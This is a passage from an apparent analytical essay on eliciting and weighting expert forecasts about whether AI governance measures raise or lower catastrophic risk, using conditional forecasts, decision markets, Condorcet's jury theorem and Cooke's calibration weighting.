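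The two groups also tended to have different cruxes. The concerned participants' strongest cruxes were mostly about research on aligning AI with human aims, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Evidence that would reassure one group might therefore have little effect on the other. A strong crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that participants would see such a change as a sign of important new information, but participants could also simply be deferring to their peers.

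Most of the disagreement seems to have been about causal models, especially timing. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, such as very low human well-being, the medians were much closer: 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the sceptics.

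The definition of catastrophe, which required extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, explains a little of the gap. When the organisers asked instead about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median rose several-fold to 1 percent, but the concerned group's was 32 percent.

Some reasons fit none of the four kinds well. Sceptics gave less weight to theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted real demonstrations of danger. They reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group reasoned from the many species that died out after humans arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* also suggests that personality may contribute to the disagreement, since sceptics tended to spend longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines.

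People whose risk estimates differ widely can still agree about policy. One sceptic wrote that a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25 percent chance. To learn about governance measures, organisers would have to pair people who disagree about whether a particular measure, such as chip controls on China, raises or lowers risk. They could ask each pair to look for something observable in the next two years that would change either person's answer, such as how quickly Chinese developers replace American chips.

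Adversarial collaborations in other fields have had more success in changing views. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 participants in 13 scientific projects. About 34 percent said they had updated their beliefs, 24 percent had not, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project but rated its quality highly. Nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, so the true record is probably worse. Those projects also produced new data for the two sides to interpret, while the participants in the AI project must wait until 2030 for the answers to most of their questions.

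Private attempts to settle disagreements about AI governance seem to have gone much the same way. Muehlhauser told the reader who thought the field had skipped basic steps that there had been a fair amount of unpublished work on intermediate goals. That work had usually failed to convince people who were not already sympathetic to its conclusions, either about which goals to pursue or about the underlying cruxes. People disagreed even about whether to make governments better informed about AI policy, though some of the objections were that it would make little difference, not that it would do harm. A call in which each person has to state the other's objection would at least make clear which objection each person holds.

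## Asking for conditional forecasts instead of opinions

People who disagree about a measure can make the disagreement easier to examine by putting it into probabilities. In a *conditional forecast*, an expert gives the probability of an outcome on the assumption that something else happens. To find out whether a measure helps or harms, researchers define a bad outcome *B*, ask for its probability with the measure *M* and without it, and subtract:

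Δ = P(*B* | *M*) − P(*B* | no *M*)

If an expert puts the risk at 6 percent with a licensing rule and 8 percent without it, Δ is −2 percentage points, meaning the expert expects the rule to lower the risk. A positive Δ means the expert expects the rule to do harm. Experts don't have to say whether they support the rule, which helps keep its cost and politics out of their answers.

Researchers should do the subtraction for each person before summarising the panel, because comparing the panel's medians can give the wrong sign. Three invented experts show how:

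| | Risk without the measure | Risk with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 4% | 5% | +1 |
| Second expert | 8% | 3% | −5 |
| Third expert | 15% | 16% | +1 |
| Median | 8% | 5% | +1 |

Someone who saw only the two median risks would conclude that the panel expects the measure to cut risk from 8 to 5 percent, although two of its three members think it does harm.

### Adoption as a clue about the world

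Governments are more likely to adopt a strict AI treaty after a serious accident, and a world that has had one may be more dangerous for other reasons. An expert who hears "if states adopt the treaty" may therefore picture a world that differs from today's in more than the treaty.

Suppose an expert thinks there are two ways the next few years could go:

| | Frightened world | Calm world |
|---|---|---|
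| Probability of this world | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that it adopts the treaty | 60% | 5% |
| Risk of catastrophe without the treaty | 20% | 5% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the treaty | 15% | 3% |

The treaty lowers the risk in both worlds. But three-quarters of the cases in which states adopt it occur in the frightened world (0.12 out of 0.16), so the risk is 12 percent given adoption and 6.4 percent given no adoption. An expert who answers the conditional question correctly will therefore say that risk is higher with the treaty. Imposing the treaty regardless of which world it was would lower the risk from 8 to 5.4 percent. A government deciding whether to sign needs this second quantity, which statisticians write as P(*B* | do(*M*)), the probability of *B* if we cause *M*.

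The error can also make a measure look more helpful than it is. States that sign a treaty may be more careful in other ways, and an expert who pictures such states will credit the treaty with the effects of that care.

A clear instruction can reduce the risk that respondents treat a policy's adoption as evidence about the state of the world. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked experts what economic growth would be if the United States implemented exactly one of six policies, such as a universal basic income, by the end of 2026. They told respondents to ignore the conditions under which a government might adopt each policy. Without that instruction, the basic income would have been especially hard to judge, because some respondents thought rapid AI progress would make it inevitable and so would have taken its adoption as a sign of such progress.

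### A chip agreement that divides two experts

Consider an invented agreement in which states limit how many advanced chips any developer may use. Without it, the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent. If states comply, the risk falls to 5 percent. If they evade it, the risk rises to 14 percent, because honest developers slow down while secret projects go ahead with nobody checking them. If *p* is the probability of compliance, the risk with the agreement is

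5*p* + 14(1 − *p*) = 14 − 9*p* percent

This is below 10 percent only if *p* is greater than 4/9, or about 44 percent. (It is the same break-even sum as for the audit rule discussed earlier, with a benefit of 5 points and a harm of 4.)

| | Probability of compliance | Risk without the agreement | Risk with it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 60% | 10% | 8.6% | Lowers risk by 1.4 points |
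| Second expert | 40% | 10% | 10.4% | Raises risk by 0.4 points |

Both experts accept all three risk figures, so further argument about how dangerous AI is would not resolve their disagreement. They need to know whether inspectors could find hidden chips. The threshold still depends on the risk figures. If evasion raised the risk to only 12 percent, the agreement would lower risk whenever *p* was above 2/7, or about 29 percent, and both experts would expect it to help.

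The 5 percent figure is also conditional. States may comply mainly when relations between them are good, and good relations lower the risk too. Tougher inspections that forced hostile states to comply might therefore not lower the risk to 5 percent.

An item that asks for these steps, and directs attention to what the agreement would cause, could read:

> Suppose the Senate votes on the agreement in March 2028, and one senator who is undecided until the last minute settles the result. Everything before the vote is the same either way. If the agreement fails, what is the probability that AI causes more than one million deaths worldwide by the end of 2037? If it passes, what is the probability that the main signatories comply with it through the end of 2037? If it passes and they comply, what is the probability that AI causes more than one million deaths worldwide by then? If it passes and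 they evade it, what is the probability of that many deaths?

Researchers can then calculate the risk under the agreement and show it to the expert, who may want to change an answer if the total looks wrong.

### Forecasts of biological risk with and without safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study that comes close to this method. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a story carried by Wish Pittsburgh. Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then gave new estimates under 13 scenarios about the abilities of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, and under further scenarios with safeguards.

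| What the experts assumed | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The first kind of safeguard would require AI companies to keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's restrictions. Under the second, major economies would require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Based on the median forecasts, the safeguards together would remove about nine-tenths of the increase from 0.3 to 1.25 percent.

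Unlike a rating of effectiveness, these forecasts let respondents report harm. But the 0.4 percent is for both kinds of measure together, so one could be useless or even slightly harmful if the other helps enough. The medians also don't show whether any expert expected harm, for instance because closed models would be less available to scientists who work on defences. And some respondents may have taken the safeguards as a sign that a frightening incident had occurred, since governments might impose screening only after one.

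Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. Working with SecureBio, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model already did so by April 2025. That result would have made a plain forecast outdated, but with a conditional one, readers can move from the 0.3 percent row to the 1.5 percent row. However, the rise to 1.5 percent may partly reflect fast AI progress in general rather than skill in virology, because AI reaching this level early would also be a sign of such progress.

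In a follow-up study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3 percent, but a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005 percent or less and a quarter gave 1 percent or more, a 200-fold difference between the quartiles.

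### What other panels forecast about policy

The institute also runs the three-year Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a natural place to look for forecasts of what AI policies would do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes the panel's aim as replacing bold claims about AI with precise, falsifiable forecasts.

Its ninth survey, in May and June 2026, was about major risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports how likely the median expert thought it was that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period:

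| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Panelists forecast the risk if AI progress turned out to be slow, which might happen because advanced AI is harder to build than people think. Their forecasts therefore don't show that deliberately slowing AI down would cut the risk this century from 10 to 2 percent. A slowdown forced by a government would leave AI as easy to build as before, and might push some of the work abroad or into secret projects. The written explanations give some support to the idea that slowing AI down would reduce the risk, since both optimists and pessimists argued that rapid progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. That is a reason to want more time, but not an estimate of what any particular slowdown would achieve.

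LEAP also had experts forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 50 percent chance by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported no forecast of whether such a restriction would make a catastrophe more or less likely. The tenth survey was about benefits. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes hopes of longer lives and over a million fewer deaths from disease if progress is rapid. Someone could therefore expect a slowdown to lower the risk of catastrophe and still think it does more harm than good.

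An early mistake at LEAP shows how easily people can misread a forecast that involves scenarios. Panelists had estimated what share of their fellow panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of events at the end of 2030. The institute at first presented these shares as the probability of each scenario. But someone who is sure that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" may see almost no chance that a majority will. The institute corrected its report and its post after a reader pointed out the mistake, according to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

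Karger and colleagues did ask about the effects of policies, though on the economy and not on catastrophic risk. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast economic growth and the share of adults in the labour force with each policy and with none of the six. They also answered separately whether the United States should adopt each one. Four of the policies show how far apart the two kinds of answer can be. The effects are economists' median forecasts for 2030, in percentage points:

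| Policy | Annual growth | Labour force participation | Economists in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on heavy users of electricity for AI (a "compute tax") | 0 | 0 | 30.5% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 0 | 0 | 62.3% |
| About $120 billion a year in federal spending to speed up AI | +0.3 | 0 | 55.8% |
| Guaranteed federal jobs | 0 | +1.0 | 13.7% |

The forecasts for the compute tax and the insurance are identical, but twice as many economists favour the insurance. Some of its supporters value it for social stability, which neither forecast measures.

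The compute tax is the closest of the six to compute governance. Its median was zero, but the economists did not all expect it to do nothing. In their written explanations, many thought it would slow investment a little or move data centres abroad, while a few thought it would preserve jobs by making AI more expensive than human labour. They were not asked about its effect on catastrophic risk, which could be large or small, good or bad, regardless of its effect on growth.

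### Answers that contradict each other

Probabilities have to obey rules that opinions do not, and people often break them. If *q* is the chance that states adopt a treaty, an expert's overall forecast should satisfy

P(*B*) = *q* × P(*B* | *M*) + (1 − *q*) × P(*B* | no *M*)

The overall risk must therefore lie between the two conditional risks. An expert who gives 8 percent with the treaty, 10 percent without it and 12 percent overall has got at least one of these numbers wrong.

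Karger and colleagues checked whether each expert's overall forecast lay within the range of that expert's forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. They wrote to experts whose forecasts failed this check, and excluded their answers for that outcome if they did not fix them. Under a stricter test that accounted for each person's stated uncertainty, 11 to 21 percent of the economists' answers were inconsistent with one another, depending on the question. Some of these inconsistencies may come from the curves the researchers fitted to the answers rather than from the economists' beliefs.

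People who are asked to revise their numbers may only adjust one figure until the sum works, so the new numbers may be no closer to what they believe. The researchers also contacted an expert who thought AI progress would push an outcome in the opposite direction from the one more than 85 percent of respondents expected. They explained that nobody had to change an answer. This check is a sensible way to catch typing errors, but it would be risky in a survey about whether governance measures help or harm, because a reminder sent only to the minority could persuade some people who expect harm to abandon a considered view. Sending everyone the same reminder would avoid this.

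An expert's overall risk estimate must lie between their conditional forecasts with and without a treaty, but it need not lie between their causal forecasts for imposing and banning it. Suppose that in half of all possible worlds people are frightened and always adopt the treaty, which cuts their risk from 10 to 6 percent. In the other half people are calm and never adopt it, and their risk is 4 percent, which the treaty would raise to 6. The overall risk is 5 percent, but it would be 6 percent if the treaty were imposed everywhere and 7 percent if it were banned everywhere. These three figures are consistent, but an automated range check would reject them.

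### Very small probabilities

An event with an annual probability of 0.3 percent happens about once in 330 years, and few people have an intuitive sense of how that differs from 0.2 percent. If respondents round to whole percentages, a measure that cuts the risk by a third will seem to have no effect.

One remedy is to ask experts how many times as likely the outcome would be with the measure in force as without it. Two experts who put the risk at 0.005 percent and 1 percent can then discover that they both expect the measure to halve it. This assumes that people can judge a proportional change better than the starting level. A funder still needs the starting level, because halving the risk lowers it by 0.0025 percentage points on the first expert's estimate and by 0.5 percentage points on the second's.

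Another approach is to assume that part of the danger has already arrived, as in the biological risk study's scenario where half of non-experts could make influenza. This makes the numbers larger and easier to compare, but the forecast then covers only a measure's effects from that point on. For example, a ban on publishing model weights might help once AI has dangerous skills and also change how soon AI acquires them. The forecast would miss the second effect.

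### Outcomes too distant to check

Researchers can't score a forecast for 2100 in time to learn from it, but they can look for an event whose outcome will be known soon and should change the long-term forecast. Parry and colleagues used a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks over eight weeks, some with only the internet and others with LLMs as well. Forecasters predicted the trial's results and estimated what the outbreak risk would be given different possible results from a repeat in 2026.

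The median forecaster expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the LLM group to complete the three main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent, and the difference between the groups could easily be chance. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning this, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. If a repeat found that 25 percent succeeded with LLMs and 5 percent without, the median would rise to 0.7 percent. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its result is weak evidence about the much stronger models now available.

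Forecasts of the outbreak risk were also much closer together in the second survey. By then, respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so conformity may explain some of the convergence, as it can in a Delphi study.

A nearer-term indicator is useful only if it stays correlated with the outcome. For the chip agreement, researchers could ask whether by 2029 inspectors will find the declared number of chips in at least 95 percent of the data centres they visit. A state that wanted to cheat could keep the declared number of chips at its declared sites and put extra chips elsewhere. The indicator would then look good even as the risk rose.

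Breaking a forecast into steps is the other common remedy. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* converts the results of capability tests into an estimate of yearly deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers. Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar medians, but all of the forecasts were highly uncertain. Separate steps make it easier to see where two people disagree, as with compliance in the chip example. However, the method depends on the list of steps being complete and on each probability taking the earlier steps into account. Multiplying many cautious guesses can also produce a tiny overall probability that nobody would have given directly.

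Published forecasts could already supply some links of such a chain. Karger and colleagues asked respondents how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress would be if the government spent the $120 billion a year. If some other policy moved 5 percentage points of probability from rapid to slow progress, then with LEAP's figures for 2100 the risk of catastrophe would fall by 0.05 × (10 − 2), or 0.4 percentage points. This calculation relies on two assumptions that people dispute when they argue about slowing AI: that the policy affects risk only through the pace of AI, and that progress slowed by law is as safe as naturally slow progress.

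### The forecast for the road not taken

Even when the outcome is near, only one of the two forecasts can be tested. If states sign the chip agreement, nobody will find out what would have happened without it. This is a problem for *decision markets*, in which traders bet on the result of each option and the decision-maker then picks the option with the best forecast. As *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) explains, the organiser cancels bets on the options that weren't chosen, which can give traders a reason to misreport what they expect.

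Suppose the market forecast is a 9 percent risk with the agreement and a 12 percent risk without it, and a trader knows that the second figure should be 10. Correcting that figure earns the trader nothing if the government signs. So the trader lowers it to 10 but also raises the forecast with the agreement to 13. The government then rejects the agreement, the organiser cancels the false bet at no loss to the trader, and the correct bet pays. A trader with no interest in the policy can therefore profit by steering the government to the more dangerous option.

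*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a way to make honest forecasts pay best. The decision-maker chooses partly at random, so that every option has some chance of being picked, and adjusts the payments for those chances. A lottery would also remove the gap between conditional and causal questions, because a treaty adopted by coin toss gives no information about how frightened the world is. But the method assumes the government will follow the lottery even when it picks the option that looks worse. That is hard to imagine for a treaty, though an agency might accept it when deciding which companies to audit first.

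Forecasters can also be paid without using the outcome at all. *Self-resolving* markets reward each forecaster according to what later participants forecast. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that these markets produce truthful answers only if participants share a common prior, meaning that they would hold the same beliefs if they had seen the same evidence. The sceptics and concerned researchers in the adversarial collaboration do not seem to have had a common prior, since they disagreed almost as much after two months as they had at the start. On a panel like theirs, such payments could reward members for guessing one another's opinions.

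## How much weight a panel's answer deserves in a decision

How far a decision-maker should trust a panel's majority depends partly on whether the experts make the same mistakes. Suppose 70 of 100 experts say that a licensing rule for large training runs would lower risk. If each expert is usually right and they make different mistakes, the rule would almost certainly lower risk. But if they all relied on the same argument, their answers may be little better as evidence than that argument alone.

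### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than the people in it. His theorem covers questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), every voter must have the same probability of being right, that probability must be above one half, and the voters must be right or wrong independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 100 percent.

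For *n* voters, this probability is the sum of

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

over every *k* greater than *n*/2, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* voters are right. With five experts who are each right 60 percent of the time, the chance that exactly three are right is 34.6 percent, for four it is 25.9 percent and for all five 7.8 percent. The majority is therefore right about 68 percent of the time. With 101 such experts, the figure is about 98 percent.

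| How often each expert is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 98% |
| 55% | 59% | 84% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 2% |

The last row shows that the theorem's effect reverses when each expert is right less than half the time, so adding experts makes the majority less likely to be right. Adding people can also make the majority less reliable when the newcomers know less than the original members. If three experts are each right 80 percent of the time, their majority is right about 90 percent of the time, but adding two people who are only guessing lowers that to 82 percent.

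The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer. There is a correct answer to whether a licensing rule would lower the probability of more than a million deaths from AI by 2037, even if nobody can discover it. The question "Do you support the rule?" may not have one, because people can weigh safety against freedom differently without anyone being mistaken.

### What happens when experts share their mistakes

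Experts can write their answers in separate rooms and still fail the independence condition. If they have all read the same misleading paper, one expert's error makes the others' errors more likely. Let *ρ* be the correlation between any two experts' being right, so that 0 means independence and 1 means that they are always right or wrong together. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which applies the theorem to teams of AI models, uses this approximation for the number of independent votes that *N* correlated ones are worth:

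*N*(effective) = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

If 101 experts' answers have a correlation of 0.2, they are equivalent to 101 ÷ 21, or about five, independent experts. The majority is then right about 68 percent of the time, rather than the 98 percent expected if all 101 were independent. A panel of 1,000 would hardly help, since at this correlation the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found similar limits for numerical estimates and described the upper bounds as remarkably low.

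Such a correlation can arise when experts rely on the same argument. Suppose most experts judge chip controls by the same argument about how China will respond. There is a 70 percent chance that the argument is sound, in which case each expert has a 75 percent chance of being right. If it is misleading, each has only a 25 percent chance. The average expert is then right 60 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25), and the correlation is about 0.22. However many experts join the panel, its majority will be right no more than 70 percent of the time, because it will usually be wrong when the argument is misleading. About three-quarters of the panel will agree whether the argument is sound or misleading, so nobody can tell which it is from the vote.

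When a panel's members are independent, the margin of their vote helps show how likely the majority is to be right. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, consider 14 advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time. Before the vote, their majority has a 93.8 percent chance of being right. If they then split 8 to 6, that chance falls to 84.5 percent. Assuming both answers looked equally likely beforehand, the odds that the majority is right are (0.7 ÷ 0.3) to the power of the margin, here (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1. By the same formula, a split of 51 to 49 among 100 such advisers deserves the same confidence as 8 to 6.

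A few dissenters don't discredit a panel. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers will dissent about 61 percent of the time. Unanimity can be less reassuring than it looks, because shared errors make it more likely that everyone is wrong.

### Are AI governance experts independent?

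There is some direct evidence that respondents' views are not independent. In an August 2023 survey, people invited to the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for those who help run the effective altruism community, rated how far their own organisation's priorities ended up deferring to Open Philanthropy. On a scale from 1 (no deference) to 7 (total deference), the mean was 4.4, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The mean for deference to the Centre for Effective Altruism was 2.1. Forty-one of the 45 invitees completed the survey, so non-response probably doesn't explain the difference.

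The mean of 4.4 identifies one common influence on a community that supplies many of the people in surveys about extreme risks from AI, but it does not translate into a correlation. The question was about organisations' priorities across every cause, including global poverty and animal welfare, and an organisation can follow a funder's priorities because it needs the money while its staff privately disagree. The invitees also answered quickly and were not chosen as experts on AI governance.

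This matters most when the funder also uses the survey. If some of the 107 respondents to the Rethink Priorities survey had taken their views on chip controls from Open Philanthropy's staff, Open Philanthropy would partly have been counting its own opinion again.

Survey organisers can check whether experts are relying on the same source by asking which argument, paper or person most influenced their answer. If 40 of 70 supporters of a measure name the same paper, checking that paper is probably more useful than recruiting another 40 experts. Respondents can't report influences they have forgotten or never noticed.

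Complete independence isn't always desirable, because experts who discuss a measure become less independent but may correct one another's mistakes. Suppose discussion raises the correlation among 101 experts from 0.2 to 0.5 and each expert's chance of being right from 60 to 70 percent. The effective number of votes falls from about five to two, but the majority's chance of being right rises from roughly 67 to 73 percent under the same approximation. If discussion left individual accuracy at 60 percent, the panel would be less reliable than before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deliberation can usually be expected to improve judgements, but it can also spread misleading evidence or bad leadership.

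### How often experts are right

The theorem provides no basis for the 60 percent figure. Nobody has a large record of past judgements about whether governance measures would help or harm, matched with the true answers. The closest evidence comes from forecasts of other things.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has collected political experts' forecasts since the 1980s. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he says that events to which experts gave a 90 percent chance happened only about 70 percent of the time. According to the same interview, experts are very good at posing questions and imagining possible futures, which is a reason to read a survey's written comments at least as carefully as its ratings.

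Critics of expertise have made too much of this work. It showed that specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, and had trouble beating simple extrapolation when they forecast policy changes, changes of leader and economic indicators. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that it never showed experts to be no better than chance.

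Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The samples were small and the forecasters had little time, so the evidence is modest. If the pattern carried over to AI, specialists might be more useful for predicting how soon China can make its own advanced chips than for predicting whether an agreement between governments will last.

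The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is closer to the subject. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on these short-term questions. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend.

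Both groups underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance of this happening by 2025, and experts 8.6 percent. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. The experts were less wrong, but both groups forecast poorly on a subject that affects almost every governance measure.

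In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) compared predictions about 66 research projects with the results. The average forecast was a good guide to the actual effect, though forecasters tended to overestimate effects. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Expertise in the relevant field did not improve accuracy, and the more confident forecasters were less accurate. Giving confident experts extra weight could therefore make a panel's answer worse.

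These records mostly concern estimates of how large or how likely something is. In a trial by METR, a group that tests AI systems, experts got the direction of an effect wrong. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 experienced software developers carry out 246 tasks and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 39 percent, and machine learning experts predicted 38 percent. AI increased the time by 19 percent. Even after finishing, the developers believed that AI had saved them 20 percent of their time.

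One trial can't show how often experts misjudge the direction of an effect. But before this trial, the close agreement between two professions would have looked like good evidence, and both turned out to be wrong.

Evidence is mixed on whether experts predict the effects of public messages better than laypeople do. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), political professionals did no better than laypeople at predicting the effects of 172 campaign messages on 21 issues. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and practitioners predicted the effects of health messages more accurately than laypeople, though every group overestimated those effects. Neither study addresses the harder question of whether a successful campaign about AI would lower the risk, so experts who can pick a persuasive message may still be wrong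 about the campaign's overall effect.

There is also reason to expect experts to be less accurate on the questions in these surveys than on questions in general. Researchers survey experts on whether a measure helps or harms because the question is confusing, and funders focus most on the measures that split the panel. People who are right about most things can still be wrong more than half the time on confusing questions. A decision-maker should therefore check whether a conclusion would still hold if each expert were right only 50 or 55 percent of the time.

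### Cooke's method

If some experts are more accurate than others, giving everyone an equal vote wastes information. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that an arbitrarily chosen series of voters is very unlikely to satisfy the theorem's conclusion unless more competent voters get more weight. Applying such weights requires finding out which experts are more competent.

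The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that tests experts with questions whose answers the organisers know but the experts do not. For each quantity, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. If the expert judges uncertainty well, about 5 percent of the true values will fall below the 5th percentile, 45 percent between the 5th percentile and the median, 45 percent between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5 percent above the 95th percentile.

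The *calibration score* measures how closely the share of true values in each of an expert's four ranges matches the share that should fall there. Let *N* be the number of true values, *s*ᵢ the actual share in each range, and *p*ᵢ the share that should fall there. The organisers calculate 2*N* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ ÷ *p*ᵢ), then use a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom to estimate how often a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The *information score* is higher for narrower ranges, so experts can't score well just by giving very wide ones. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a chosen minimum.

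Suppose two experts each answer ten test questions. Two true values fall outside the first expert's 90 percent ranges, one on each side, and six fall outside the second's, three on each side. The remaining values lie equally above and below the medians. The second expert gives much narrower ranges, and the information scores are invented:

| | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| True values outside the 90% range | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
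| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 1 | 2 |
| Product | 0.83 | 0.0036 |
| Share of the total weight | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The second expert gains little weight from giving precise answers, because that precision was unjustified. With a typical minimum for calibration, this expert would get no weight.

Testing experts on questions with known answers works best when those questions resemble the real ones. An engineer who can estimate past failure rates of valves can probably estimate the failure rate of a new valve. Organisers could test AI governance experts on how many advanced chips a country imported last year or how many companies met a reporting deadline. Good answers would show that the experts know the facts and the limits of their knowledge, but might not show that they can predict how governments and companies would react to a chip ban, which is the main point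 of dispute.

Few questions about whether a measure helped or harmed have known answers. Most proposed measures have never been in force. When a government does adopt one, nobody can observe what would have happened without it, which also limits the scoring of conditional forecasts. The harm people fear most may also be decades away. Old predictions are of limited help, since Open Philanthropy found that many historical long-range forecasts were too imprecise to score, and that others can be hard to check because the information is private, unreliable or missing.

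Randomised trials in other fields could supply some test questions, such as whether a particular programme raised or lowered school attendance. On 20 questions with two possible answers, an expert who is right 60 percent of the time would get 12 right on average, but someone who guesses has a 25 percent chance of doing at least that well. Distinguishing the two with reasonable confidence takes about 150 questions, and few busy people would answer that many about other subjects before starting on AI.

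Short-term forecasting records don't help choose between the two sides on long-term risk. In the tournament, accuracy on the questions with known outcomes was almost uncorrelated with participants' estimates of risk by 2100, so giving accurate forecasters more weight would have barely changed the disagreement. Until organisers have tests closer to the question the panel is answering, weighting experts equally and reporting the results separately for each type of expert is easier to defend.

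### Surveying opinion or working backwards

Some people who work on AI safety think surveys are the wrong tool for choosing goals. One critic argued in an online discussion that researchers should start from the outcome they want, such as avoiding a catastrophe, and work backwards to what would have to happen first. They should then criticize their own plans to find the main barriers. This could uncover goals nobody had thought of, whereas a survey mostly collects opinions on an existing list.

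Another participant's list of important strategic questions for AI governance had included how much computing power Chinese developers will have. The critic replied that the answer matters mainly if the world sets up a legal regime based on access to chips, because it would help show how much Chinese cooperation the regime needs. But such a regime would probably need China's agreement in any case, so the question matters less than it seems to.

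Asking what a plan needs in order to work is useful, and a questionnaire is unlikely to lead experts to do so. If a plan cannot work without inspectors who can find hidden chips, developing ways to find them is worth considering even if no survey lists it. If experts share a blind spot, a fixed list will have it too, however many of them answer.

Working backwards still depends on premises, and one person's plan relies only on that person's premises. The conclusion about China would change if the United States and its allies could run an effective regime alone for five years. If a survey showed that half of the experts believe they could, the critic would know which premise needs work, and a funder would know that the argument about computing power is less settled than it looks. Muehlhauser found with unpublished work on such goals that reasoning that convinces one office may convince few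 people outside it.

The critic also accepted that surveys can create common knowledge, as the company employees' letter on pacing could. A survey would be useful for this even if the opinions in it were poor evidence about whether a measure lowers risk.

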